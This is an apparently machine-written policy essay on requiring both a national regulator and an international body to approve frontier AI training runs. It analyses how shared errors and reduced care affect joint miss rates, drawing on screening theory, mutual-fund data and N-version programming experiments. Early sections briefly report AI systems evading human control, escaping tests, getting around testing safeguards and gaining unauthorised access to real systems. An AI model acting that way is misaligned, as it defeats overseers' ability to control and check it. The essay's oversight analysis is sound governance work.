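# When two regulators must both approve a frontier AI training run: shared errors and reduced care

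## What a two-approval rule for AI training runs would require

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it does well at what its developer is training it to do. A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale or highest capability of its time. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would have a public authority review each frontier run before it starts. A two-approval rule would allow the run to start only if a national regulator and an international body both approved it, so either one could block it.

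Contributors to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, trace the use of "frontier" for AI models to a white paper they co-wrote in July 2023. They applied it to models capable enough to threaten public safety severely, for instance by helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction or by evading human control. Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations it takes. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2. Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030, in a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts. By 2024 several governments had settled on around 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for extra scrutiny.

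### Why anyone would review a run before it starts

Belfield argues against waiting until a model has been trained and tested to decide whether to allow it, because governments often learn what a model can do only after training, sometimes only after release, and by then someone may have stolen the weights. Approval at release would also come too late to stop a model that breaks out of its test. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published in September, a group of national leaders warn that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

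Frontier runs are also unusually easy to find. They need enormous, power-hungry buildings full of scarce chips, and Belfield thinks a regulator could concentrate on five to ten companies worldwide. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each item under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Regulators already grant or withhold permission for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments, so requiring approval in advance has precedent. But the argument assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that capability will keep following computing power. A compute threshold would catch fewer runs if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let developers do without giant data centres.

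Some supporters of regulation want it to come later than the training run. A June 2026 article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues for a power to pause a model at release, modeled on stress tests for banks, because that keeps regulators out of training, testing and refining altogether. Reviewing before the run also has a drawback, because there is no model to test yet and the reviewer has to judge a forecast.

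### One application, from file to decision

No government operates a two-approval process, so the following steps add an international veto to the national procedure that Belfield sketches.

A company that plans a training run above the compute threshold notifies its national regulator and files a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Builders of nuclear power plants already submit safety cases. In Belfield's version, the safety case would probably include evidence about the model's expected capabilities and risks, details of how the company will protect its information, and a plan for testing the model. Independent risk assessors may read it and comment before the regulator decides. The burden of proof is on the company, so the run does not go ahead if the regulator is unsure that the risks are low enough.

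The international body receives the same file, either at the same time as the national regulator or after the national decision. The order matters because, in the second case, the body already knows the national decision when it makes its own. In either case, it decides under the same burden. The run starts only if both regulators approve. Otherwise, the company can revise the file and try again, or give up. During the run, evaluators can test the partly trained model, and auditors can compare the data centre's usage reports with what the company declared.

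A two-approval rule would need to keep a training run on hold until both regulators answer. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a US federal framework with the opposite default. It includes a mandatory government evaluation before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator cannot block a release and that developers can ship if the evaluation misses its deadline. The requirement therefore constrains developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. Under a two-approval rule, an understaffed international body would delay runs instead of letting them through by default, and companies and governments would press it to sign quickly.

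Enforcement is harder for the international body than for the national regulator, which can take a company to court. An international body has no police, so its refusal binds only if states have agreed to enforce it. Belfield proposes enforcement through control of hardware. Governments would let only developers who submit to oversight accumulate the chips for a frontier run, and states without a certified regulatory regime could not import advanced chips.

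Secrecy is also a problem, because the file describes a company's most valuable project and how the company guards it, and the international body's staff may include citizens of rival states. A company that fears leaks has a strong incentive to give that body a less detailed file than it gives the first regulator.

### Dangerous runs, misses and false refusals

Here, a dangerous run is one that a reviewer with all the obtainable facts would refuse. A run that goes wrong for a reason nobody could have discovered beforehand doesn't count, because no reviewer missed anything. This definition assumes that the two regulators agree on how much risk is too much, which in practice they would have to negotiate and write down.

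A reviewer misses when it approves a dangerous run. Its miss rate, *m*, is the probability that it approves a run, given that the run is dangerous. Its false refusal rate, *r*, is the probability that it refuses a run, given that the run is safe. The joint miss rate, *J*, is the probability that both reviewers approve a run, given that the run is dangerous. *J* matters most for safety because, under a two-approval rule, a dangerous run can start legally only if both reviewers miss it.

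In a hypothetical set of 100 dangerous applications, the national regulator approves 20, a miss rate of 0.20, and the international body approves 25, a miss rate of 0.25. If both approve 12 of the same applications, *J* is 0.12, and the second veto has stopped 8 of the 20 dangerous runs that the national regulator would have let through. *J* can never exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, and how far below it falls depends on how often both reviewers miss the same applications. Multiplying the rates, which here gives an expected 5 joint approvals, is valid only if the reviewers' misses are unrelated.

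Requiring two approvals can also stop more safe runs than requiring one. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10 out of 100 safe applications, the rule stops between 10 and 20 of them, depending on how many both reviewers refuse.

Nobody will learn these rates from experience any time soon. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, and Belfield expects each capable company to attempt a frontier run once or twice a year, so a busy year would bring about ten applications. If one in ten were dangerous, a regulator would need decades of records to tell a joint miss rate of 0.12 from one of 0.05, and it could keep those records only if it noticed its own misses. Evidence on how double review performs therefore has to come from other fields.

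### What people have proposed

Some proposals call for a national veto over training and others for an international one. Proposals that explicitly call for both on the same run are harder to find.

Belfield would give the power to approve training runs to national regulators. Companies would at first only notify their government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need the regulator's approval. Above the national regulators, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to develop safety standards, monitor and inspect, and spread access to the technology's benefits. The agency would not approve individual runs, but would influence them indirectly through the standards that national regulators apply and the threat of losing chips. ControlAI, a campaign group, also proposes that national regulators license frontier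 developers, with a view to safety before, during and after development.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, came closer in 2023. Its framework sorted models into tiers by computing power and capability. For a run at 10²⁶ FLOP, the national authority with jurisdiction over the lab had to approve a safety plan before training. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the approval had to come from an international agency. The framework lists only the agency's approval at the higher tier, so on the plain reading each run has one approver. If the duties are read as cumulative, a run at 10²⁷ FLOP would also need the national approval required at 10²⁶, which would make this a two-approval rule. Several authorities could have a veto at a later stage, because a model in the 10²⁶ tier needed approval before deployment from the national authorities wherever people could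 use it.

Other drafts would give international bodies the power to interrupt training runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes audits development above a compute threshold and may pause it if the risks are unacceptable. In the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Article IV* lets an international agency pause a run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour. A state that discovers a run above the treaty's thresholds must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the agency's approval. A power to pause is weaker than a required approval in that a run continues unless somebody stops it, so an inattentive agency would let it continue.

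The most recent contribution is a pair of articles by Martin and Kelly from November 2026. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If they are right, one practical obstacle to a two-approval rule is smaller, since an international veto does little good when nobody can check whether a refused run took place anyway. But a two-approval rule would require more than auditing, because a state can admit auditors without giving them the power to refuse a run.

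### What exists in late 2026

The United States has drifted into reviewing frontier models at release. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and widened access only after the administration agreed in July. The administration reportedly finished a framework for such reviews in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing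 System* gives this history and describes the scheme as voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the events make its description plausible. In October the White House and leading AI companies added a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes as a path towards self-regulation.

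Legislatures have asked for less than a two-approval rule would. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts up to June 2026, including state laws from California, New York and Illinois and the European Union's code of practice. The texts share four duties: developers must adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. Getting permission to train is not one of the shared duties. Even mandatory outside evaluation of models proved contentious. Lawmakers in California and New York included it in their bills and then removed it, while Illinois kept it.

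Internationally, there are declarations. The September call asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment, and asks members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The power to convene states is much weaker than the power to refuse an application. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by September 22, but that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not. More than 30 countries had signed by mid-October, according to Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. Komaitis supports the testing but doubts the institution, arguing that too few public bodies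 can examine a frontier model independently and that governments risk depending on the companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. Komaitis proposes building many centres of expertise and connecting them. The objection also applies to a two-approval rule, because a second regulator without its own expertise would add little to the first regulator's review.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on November 9, covers earlier stages of development. It commits them to strict compliance with safety standards throughout a model's lifecycle, subject to independent evaluation and oversight by national authorities. Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training. The signatories include the United Kingdom, France and Japan, but not the United States or China. The declaration does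 not create an international body to approve training runs.

None of these laws, schemes or declarations requires two approvals for a training run, and the American and European laws let a developer begin training without permission. Governments that wanted a two-approval rule would have to create both vetoes and persuade the countries that host the leading labs to accept the international one.

Even then, the two reviewers might miss the same dangers, because they would be using much the same evidence and methods. Each might also take less care over an application, knowing that the other was checking it.

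## How a second approval changes the odds

Suppose first that each regulator behaves as it would alone, reading the file just as carefully and refusing the same runs. Simple arithmetic then gives the effect of the second approval, and separates the damage that shared errors can do from the damage that only a change in behaviour can do.

### If the reviewers' errors are unrelated

Write *mA* for the national regulator's miss rate and *mB* for the international body's. If their misses are unrelated, the joint miss rate is the product of the two:

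*J* = *mA* × *mB*

If two reviewers make errors independently and each misses 10% of dangerous runs, 1% of dangerous runs get past both. Requiring both approvals also blocks more safe runs. If each reviewer approves 90% of safe runs, both approve 81%, so false refusals rise from 10% to 19%.

If there are ten applications a year, one of them dangerous, a single reviewer with these error rates would let a dangerous run start about once a decade and wrongly refuse about 9 safe runs in that time. Requiring approval from two reviewers would reduce dangerous starts to about one a century, but increase wrongly refused safe runs to about 17 a decade.

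These odds are for a single application, but a company could apply again. If it submitted the same dangerous run three times, and the reviewers' errors were independent from one attempt to the next, the run would be approved at least once 27% of the time with one reviewer and about 3% of the time with two. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, since a reviewer who misreads a file once is likely to misread it again. Still, letting companies resubmit unchanged files makes review somewhat less effective.

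### The worst that shared error can do

The product formula fails once the errors are correlated, but *J* still can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. If the national regulator approves 10 of 100 dangerous runs, at most those 10 can get both approvals, whatever the international body decides. The same reasoning works with the reviewers swapped.

The limit holds however correlated the regulators' errors are, because the argument doesn't depend on correlation. At worst, the international body misses every dangerous run that the national regulator misses, and *J* equals *mA*. The second approval then adds no safety, and it is a drawback if the international body refuses safe runs, but it doesn't let through any dangerous run that the national regulator would have stopped. At the other extreme, two reviewers with opposite blind spots might never miss the same dangerous run, which would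 be better than if their errors were independent.

So a second approval can make dangerous runs more likely to start only if it changes somebody's behavior. The national regulator might take less care or refuse fewer doubtful runs, and either would raise *mA*. A legislature might pay for the international body by cutting the national regulator's staff. Companies could also change how many dangerous runs they propose, which would affect how many start, since *J* is a rate per dangerous application.

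### Two kinds of redundancy

An aircraft that can fly on either of its two engines loses power only if both fail. Under a two-approval rule, a dangerous training run starts only if both regulators fail to stop it. People call both arrangements redundancy because the bad outcome requires two failures.

An aircraft can keep flying on either of its two engines, but a training run needs both approvals to start. One reviewer's needless refusal therefore stops the run, whereas a flight continues if one engine cuts out needlessly. If each reviewer had a 10% error rate and their errors were unrelated, a system that required only one approval would wrongly refuse just 1% of safe runs, but it would let 19% of dangerous ones start.

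*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; final version 1986) compares two ways of screening projects, called a hierarchy and a polyarchy. In a hierarchy, one bureau screens every project and passes the ones it accepts to a higher bureau, which must also accept them. In a polyarchy, two firms screen projects separately, and a project that one firm rejects can still go to the other. If each screener independently accepts a given project with probability *p*, a hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2*p*(1 − *p*), whether the project is good or bad. A two-approval rule is a hierarchy in this sense, even if neither regulator outranks the other.

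Sah and Stiglitz also considered veto rules, under which a project goes ahead unless somebody objects. They showed that, if coordination costs nothing, a project that any one screener can veto is as likely to go ahead as one that every screener must accept. In theory, a power to block a training run therefore has the same effect as a required approval, but only if both regulators reach a decision on every case.

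A spaceflight agency can also err in two ways, by launching a vehicle that isn't fit or by holding back one that is. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), the political scientist Larry Heimann extended Martin Landau's work on redundancy in public administration to cover both kinds of error, and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. When both errors matter, advice to add redundancy is incomplete because the effect depends on how the offices' approvals combine. Requiring another office to approve every launch makes an unfit launch less likely and a needless delay more likely, while letting another office approve launches on its own has the opposite effects.

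### Which mistake is worse

A run should presumably go ahead if both reviewers approve it and not if both refuse, so the choice of rule only affects runs on which they disagree. Sah and Stiglitz used this to argue that a hierarchy, in which both screeners must accept a project, is better if the projects with mixed reviews would, taken together, lose money.

Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, applied the same reasoning to two regulators. Let *d* be the share of applications that are dangerous, *V* the loss when a dangerous run starts, and *W* the value of a safe run. For two equally good regulators with unrelated errors, requiring both approvals is better than letting either one suffice if

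*d* × *m*(1 − *m*) × *V* > (1 − *d*) × *r*(1 − *r*) × *W*

The left side is the expected loss from dangerous runs that one particular reviewer would approve and the other would stop. The right side is the expected value of the safe runs on which they split in the same way. (Sah and Stiglitz attach the labels "type I" and "type II" to the two errors one way round and Laffont the other, so anyone comparing the papers should check which is which.)

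The same inequality determines whether requiring two approvals is better than requiring one. Adding the second reviewer stops a further fraction *m*(1 − *m*) of all dangerous runs and *r*(1 − *r*) of all safe ones. If one application in ten is dangerous and both error rates are 10%, the second approval is worthwhile when the harm from a dangerous run is more than nine times the benefit of a safe one.

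That threshold rises quickly as the national regulator improves. The second approval can only catch dangerous runs that the national regulator missed, so it stops a fraction *mA*(1 − *mB*) of them. If the national regulator missed 2% instead of 10%, an international body with 10% error rates would stop 1.8 in every 100 dangerous runs instead of 9. It would still wrongly stop 9 in every 100 safe runs, and the loss from a dangerous run would have to exceed 45 times the value of a safe one for the second approval to be worthwhile.

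Laffont thought the inequality favours requiring both approvals for questions that can threaten a whole society, such as public health or security. He gave the opposite advice for the regulators he was mainly writing about, those of industries such as gas, electricity and water in developing countries, because mistakes there don't threaten a country's survival and people who can do the job are scarce. The harm from a catastrophic frontier training run could plausibly be far more than 45 times the value of a safe run, so the size of the possible harm favours two approvals. But qualified reviewers are scarce in frontier AI too.

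With two reviewers, any fixed rule must settle disagreements by either approving or refusing the run, so it reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A third reviewer makes it possible to reduce both. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees that require different levels of consensus. If two of three reviewers must approve, and each independently misjudges 10% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones, the committee approves 2.8% of dangerous runs and refuses 2.8% of safe ones. With two reviewers who must both approve, the figures are 1% of dangerous runs and 19% of safe ones.

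### A test on mutual funds

Testing any of this is hard, because organisations rarely keep records of the good projects they turned down. But mutual funds must disclose their holdings, so a researcher can see what a fund bought, what it passed over, and how both did afterwards. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, used these disclosures to run the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's model, on 153,457 purchases by 609 American stock funds between late 2004 and early 2007.

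Csaszar sorted the funds by how they made decisions, using descriptions from the research firm Morningstar. Of these funds, 324 had a single manager, 233 required several managers to agree on each purchase, and 52 let each of several managers buy independently. Buying a stock counted as an error if it then did worse than the average of the stocks the fund might have bought, and passing one over counted as an error if it did at least as well as that average. To make funds comparable, Csaszar scored each one against 100,000 random portfolios of the same size drawn from the same stocks. Higher scores meant larger errors.

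| How the fund decides | Stocks bought per quarter | Score for bad purchases | Score for missed good stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All managers must agree | 15.9 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| One manager | 15.3 | 0.15 | −0.17 |
| Any manager can buy | 26.1 | 0.28 | −0.28 |

As Sah and Stiglitz's model predicts, funds that required agreement made smaller errors in what they bought and larger errors in what they missed than funds where any manager could buy. Both differences were statistically significant. The pattern held only for purchases. Fund managers told Csaszar that they deliberate over buying but sell semi-automatically, so it makes sense that the decision rule would matter less for sales.

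The comparison between funds that required agreement and funds with one manager is more relevant to a two-approval rule, but its result is weak. Single managers fell in the middle on both errors, but their scores did not differ significantly from those of funds that required agreement. Csaszar also compared existing funds rather than running an experiment, and assumed that co-managers decided unanimously when Morningstar's description did not say how they coordinated.

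Total error hardly differed between the three groups, because differences in bad purchases and missed opportunities roughly cancelled out. This is to be expected when nobody can predict much. A reviewer who refuses 10% of applications at random misses 90% of dangerous runs and refuses 10% of safe ones. Adding a second such reviewer, working separately, lowers the share of dangerous runs missed to 81% but raises the share of safe runs refused to 19%, a change of nine percentage points in each. Stock returns are close to unpredictable, so the funds show the trade-off between errors clearly but can't show how much a second approval adds when the reviewers are good at telling safe runs from dangerous ones.

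### When reviewers lower the bar

There is good reason to doubt that each reviewer's standard would stay fixed, as assumed so far. Companies with safe projects would be refused almost twice as often (19% of the time instead of 10%), and they would complain, probably to politicians who want the industry to grow. Heimann's *Acceptable Risks* (1997) describes agencies in this position, among them the US Food and Drug Administration, whose political superiors tell it not to hold up important advances while expecting it to prevent major accidents.

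Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier assessments of redundant agencies for taking what each agency does as given. Sah and Stiglitz had already partly dropped that assumption for economic organisations by letting screeners choose how promising a project must look before they accept it. Under their assumptions, the best standard for each screener is laxer in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy. The lower bureau knows that someone will recheck whatever it accepts, and the higher bureau knows that whatever reaches it has already passed a check. The laxer standard maximises the hierarchy's profit rather than reflecting laziness. But Sah and Stiglitz point out that, as a result, a hierarchy no longer necessarily rejects more bad projects than a polyarchy.

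Signal detection theory, which researchers first used to measure how well radar operators spotted targets, gives a way to put numbers on this. Imagine that each reviewer reduces an application to one danger score. Scores for safe runs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around an average of 0. Scores for dangerous runs follow the same curve around an average of 2, where one unit is one standard deviation. The reviewer refuses any run that scores above a cut-off *t*. Writing Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, the two error rates are

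*r* = 1 − Φ(*t*) and *m* = Φ(*t* − 2)

Raising the cut-off lowers false refusals and raises misses. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Cut-off | Safe runs refused | Dangerous runs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1.28 | 10% | 23.6% |
| One stricter reviewer | 0.88 | 19% | 13.1% |
| Two independent reviewers, original standard | 1.28 | 19% | 5.6% |
| Two independent reviewers, looser standard | 1.63 | 10% | 12.7% |
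| Two reviewers with identical scores, looser standard | 1.63 | 5.1% | 35.7% |

Adding an independent reviewer at the original standard cuts the miss rate from 23.6% to 5.6%, but raises the false refusal rate to 19%. A single reviewer with the same 19% false refusal rate would have a miss rate of 13.1%. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from refusing more runs, and the rest comes from the second review.

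Suppose the two regulators want to keep their combined rate of false refusals at the old 10%. Each can then wrongly refuse only about 5.1% of safe runs, since 0.949 × 0.949 is about 0.90. To do this, each raises its cut-off to 1.63, which increases its own miss rate to 35.7%. Together they miss 12.7%, which is more than twice the 5.6% we would predict if their standards stayed the same, but only a little over half of what one reviewer misses at the same rate of false refusals.

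The two regulators would do better still by averaging their scores and applying one cut-off to the average. They would then miss 6.1% of dangerous runs, with the same 10% rate of false refusals. Separate yes-or-no votes don't record how worried each reviewer was. If both regulators give a run a score of 1.5 and the cut-off is 1.63, both approve it, even though two fairly worrying scores together are strong evidence of danger. The 6.1% figure depends on each regulator forming its score independently before they compare notes.

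A regulator that loosens its standard assesses each run as carefully as before but accepts a higher risk score. If it takes less care, the score itself becomes less accurate, so safe and dangerous runs are harder to tell apart at any cut-off.

The last row of the table combines looser standards with shared error. Both regulators raise their cut-offs as if their errors were independent, but their scores for each run are identical. They therefore make the same decision on every application, and together they miss 35.7% of dangerous runs, just as one regulator with the looser cut-off would. The limit on *J* still holds because 35.7% is now each regulator's own miss rate, but that rate is about 1.5 times the 23.6% that a single regulator missed when it expected no help.

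## Why two reviewers miss the same dangers

Two regulators who review the same application will rarely make fully independent errors, but they won't make all the same errors either. They read much the same file, and their staff probably trained in the same field, so when one misses a danger, the other is more likely than usual to miss it too. The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly their misses go together.

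### What correlation does to the odds

If both reviewers have the same miss rate *m*, their joint miss rate is

*J* = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

The first term is what independent reviewers would miss together, and the second is the effect of correlation. At ρ = 1, *J* equals *m*, the worst case described earlier. If the miss rates differ, the formula becomes

*J* = *mA* × *mB* + ρ√(*mA*(1 − *mA*) × *mB*(1 − *mB*))

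In the earlier example of 100 dangerous applications, one regulator missed 20 and the other missed 25. These included 12 that both missed, so ρ is about 0.40.

The table gives the results for two reviewers who each miss 10% of dangerous runs and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones.

| ρ | Dangerous runs that both approve | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second stops | Safe runs that at least one refuses |
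|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 14.5% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% | 11.8% |

The last column assumes that false refusals are as strongly correlated as misses. At ρ = 0.5 the rule then stops 14.5% of safe runs instead of 19%, so correlation reduces both the benefit of a second approval and the harm from the extra safe runs it stops. Both are multiplied by 1 − ρ, so the break-even point in the earlier example stays at nine times the benefit of a safe run. The second approval achieves less, but the second regulator's salaries and delays stay the same.

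The two correlations could easily differ, though. Regulators who depend on the same incomplete file might miss the same dangers but object to different safe runs for separate reasons. If ρ is 0.5 for misses and 0 for false refusals, the break-even point doubles, and the harm must exceed 18 times the benefit.

### When both reviewers depend on the same facts

Suppose the company's file hides the hazard in 5% of dangerous cases, and the regulators have no other source of information. Both will approve those runs however carefully they read, so *J* cannot fall below 5%. If each regulator also misses about 5.3% of the remaining dangerous runs, independently of the other, each misses about 10% of all dangerous runs and *J* is about 5.3%. Something similar happened when two regulators reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX.

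Adding reviewers who read the same file would hardly help. A third and a fourth would bring the joint miss rate closer to 5%, but never below it. A second regulator with the same 10% miss rate but its own access to the facts could bring the joint rate down to 1%, if its errors were otherwise unrelated to the first one's. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) makes this argument about audits of AI agents by other AI systems. In its model, a single auditor that shares no components with the audited agent can beat any number of auditors built on the same underlying model.

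Engineers call a fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure. The European rocket Ariane 5 had two guidance computers, so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran identical software. On the rocket's first flight, in 1996, the software produced a number too large for the system to handle, and both computers shut down. The rocket broke up 39 seconds after launch.

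The usual way to put a number on this is the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from common causes. In the example of the incomplete file, β is 0.5, because hidden hazards account for half of each regulator's misses. The probability that two components both fail is then roughly

*J* ≈ β*m* + (1 − β)²*m*²

where the first term covers failures with a common cause and the second covers coincidences. Engineers estimate β with a structured checklist. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the international safety standard IEC 61508 expects values of about 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design.

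Even a small β greatly increases the chance that two very reliable parts fail together. If each part fails once in 1,000 uses, a β of 0.05 makes a joint failure about 50 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent. For reviewers who each miss 10% of dangerous runs, the same β only raises *J* from 1% to 1.4%. But there is little reason to expect such a low β from two regulators who read the same company's file, and any particular value would be close to a guess.

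### When some dangers are harder to see

Even if each regulator had its own evidence, their errors would still be correlated, because some dangers are harder to spot than others. Reviewers who have never spoken to each other will tend to miss the same hard ones.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for computer programs. They imagined a large population of programmers who all write a program to the same specification. For any input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that get it wrong, which measures how difficult the input is. If we pick two programs at random, their failures on that one input are independent, so the probability that both get *x* wrong is θ(*x*)².

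In practice nobody knows which input will come next. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both programs fail is

*J* = *m*² + Var(θ)

where *m* is the average difficulty and Var(θ) is its variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs from one input to another. A variance can't be negative, so *J* is at least *m*², and it equals *m*² only if every input is equally difficult. Setting this beside the first formula gives ρ = Var(θ) / (*m*(1 − *m*)).

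The same reasoning applies to reviewers if we replace inputs with dangerous runs. Suppose 90% of dangerous runs have a fairly obvious problem, which each reviewer misses 1% of the time. The other 10% have a subtle problem, which each reviewer misses 91% of the time. Then

*m* = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10

*J* = 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 0.083

Each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous runs, and both miss the same 8.3%. The correlation between their misses is 0.81, even though the reviewers have had no contact and nothing is hidden in either file. When the first reviewer misses a dangerous run, there is a 91% chance that the run is a subtle one, and the second reviewer will probably miss it too.

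A committee of three that requires two approvals has the same problem. Its miss rate was 2.8% with independent errors, but it is 9.8% with these subtle dangers, hardly better than one reviewer, because the majority gets a subtle run wrong even more often than a single reviewer does. Eckhardt and Lee likewise found that when programs vote, adding voters makes failure on an input more likely once more than half of the population gets that input wrong. Requiring every reviewer to approve avoids this effect of majority voting.

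Smaller variations in difficulty can matter too. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, no input causes more than 10% of the programs to fail, and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs would reduce failures about a hundredfold, whereas it would reduce them more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs failed independently.

### An experiment with 27 programs

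Software engineers hoped to make systems reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. Writing everything several times was expensive, so the method was largely limited to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models have made programs cheap.

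In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

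Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 126 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Programs from both universities contained the common faults, so attending the same university didn't explain the shared failures. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, but forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program that shared several faults with other students' programs.

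The extra programs were still worth having, because the published counts imply that two different programs picked at random would both fail on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for one program alone. That is over 30 times as many joint failures as there would be if failures were independent, even though ρ is only about 0.02. Such a small correlation has a large effect here because the joint failure rate under independence, *m*², is tiny when *m* is 0.0007. For two reviewers who each miss 10% of dangerous runs, a ρ of 0.02 would raise *J* only from 1% to about 1.2%, and even perfect correlation would raise it only to 10%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that separate work doesn't guarantee independent errors, but a poor guide to how large ρ would be for two regulators.

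Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result for years. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate, and three former students argued that the experiment was a small classroom project with inadequate testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, the developers of six programs removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

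In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two programs can fail on the same input through different mistakes. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence. Their own programs also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since tested 20 programs, written by a process much like UCLA's, and had also found that failures weren't independent. Single programs in that study failed on 0.6% of inputs on average, and groups of three voting by majority failed on 0.02%.

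Knight and Leveson had the stronger case because they had measured joint failure and their critics had not. The critics' complaint that student programs are unrealistic was fair, but their own experiments used students too. It was still unclear whether a stricter process would make shared failures rarer.

In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the controlled experiments they knew of. In all of them, several programs together were more reliable on average than one, sometimes by a lot. But this average can mislead anyone who has to rely on one particular system, because in Knight and Leveson's data some groups of three programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

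### Why engineers overestimate independence

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, points out that assuming independence lets engineers claim levels of reliability that no laboratory could demonstrate. American regulators require the safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is far too rarely to measure in a test. But if tests can show that one part fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and two such parts are assumed to fail independently, multiplication gives a probability of 1 in 100 million that both fail. Checking how often the two parts actually fail together would require the testing that the multiplication was meant to avoid.

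In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software at NASA. Experiments can't establish independence when failures are very rare, and they thought the other arguments for independence were too weak to justify assuming it.

Systems can also look more different than they are. Downer argues that separate design teams tend to produce similar designs if they come from similar professional cultures and receive the problem in similar terms. A manager can order the teams to use different designs, but then somebody has to decide which differences count. Two electrical systems might use wires of different thickness, or one might use no wires at all, and there is no rule for how much difference is enough.

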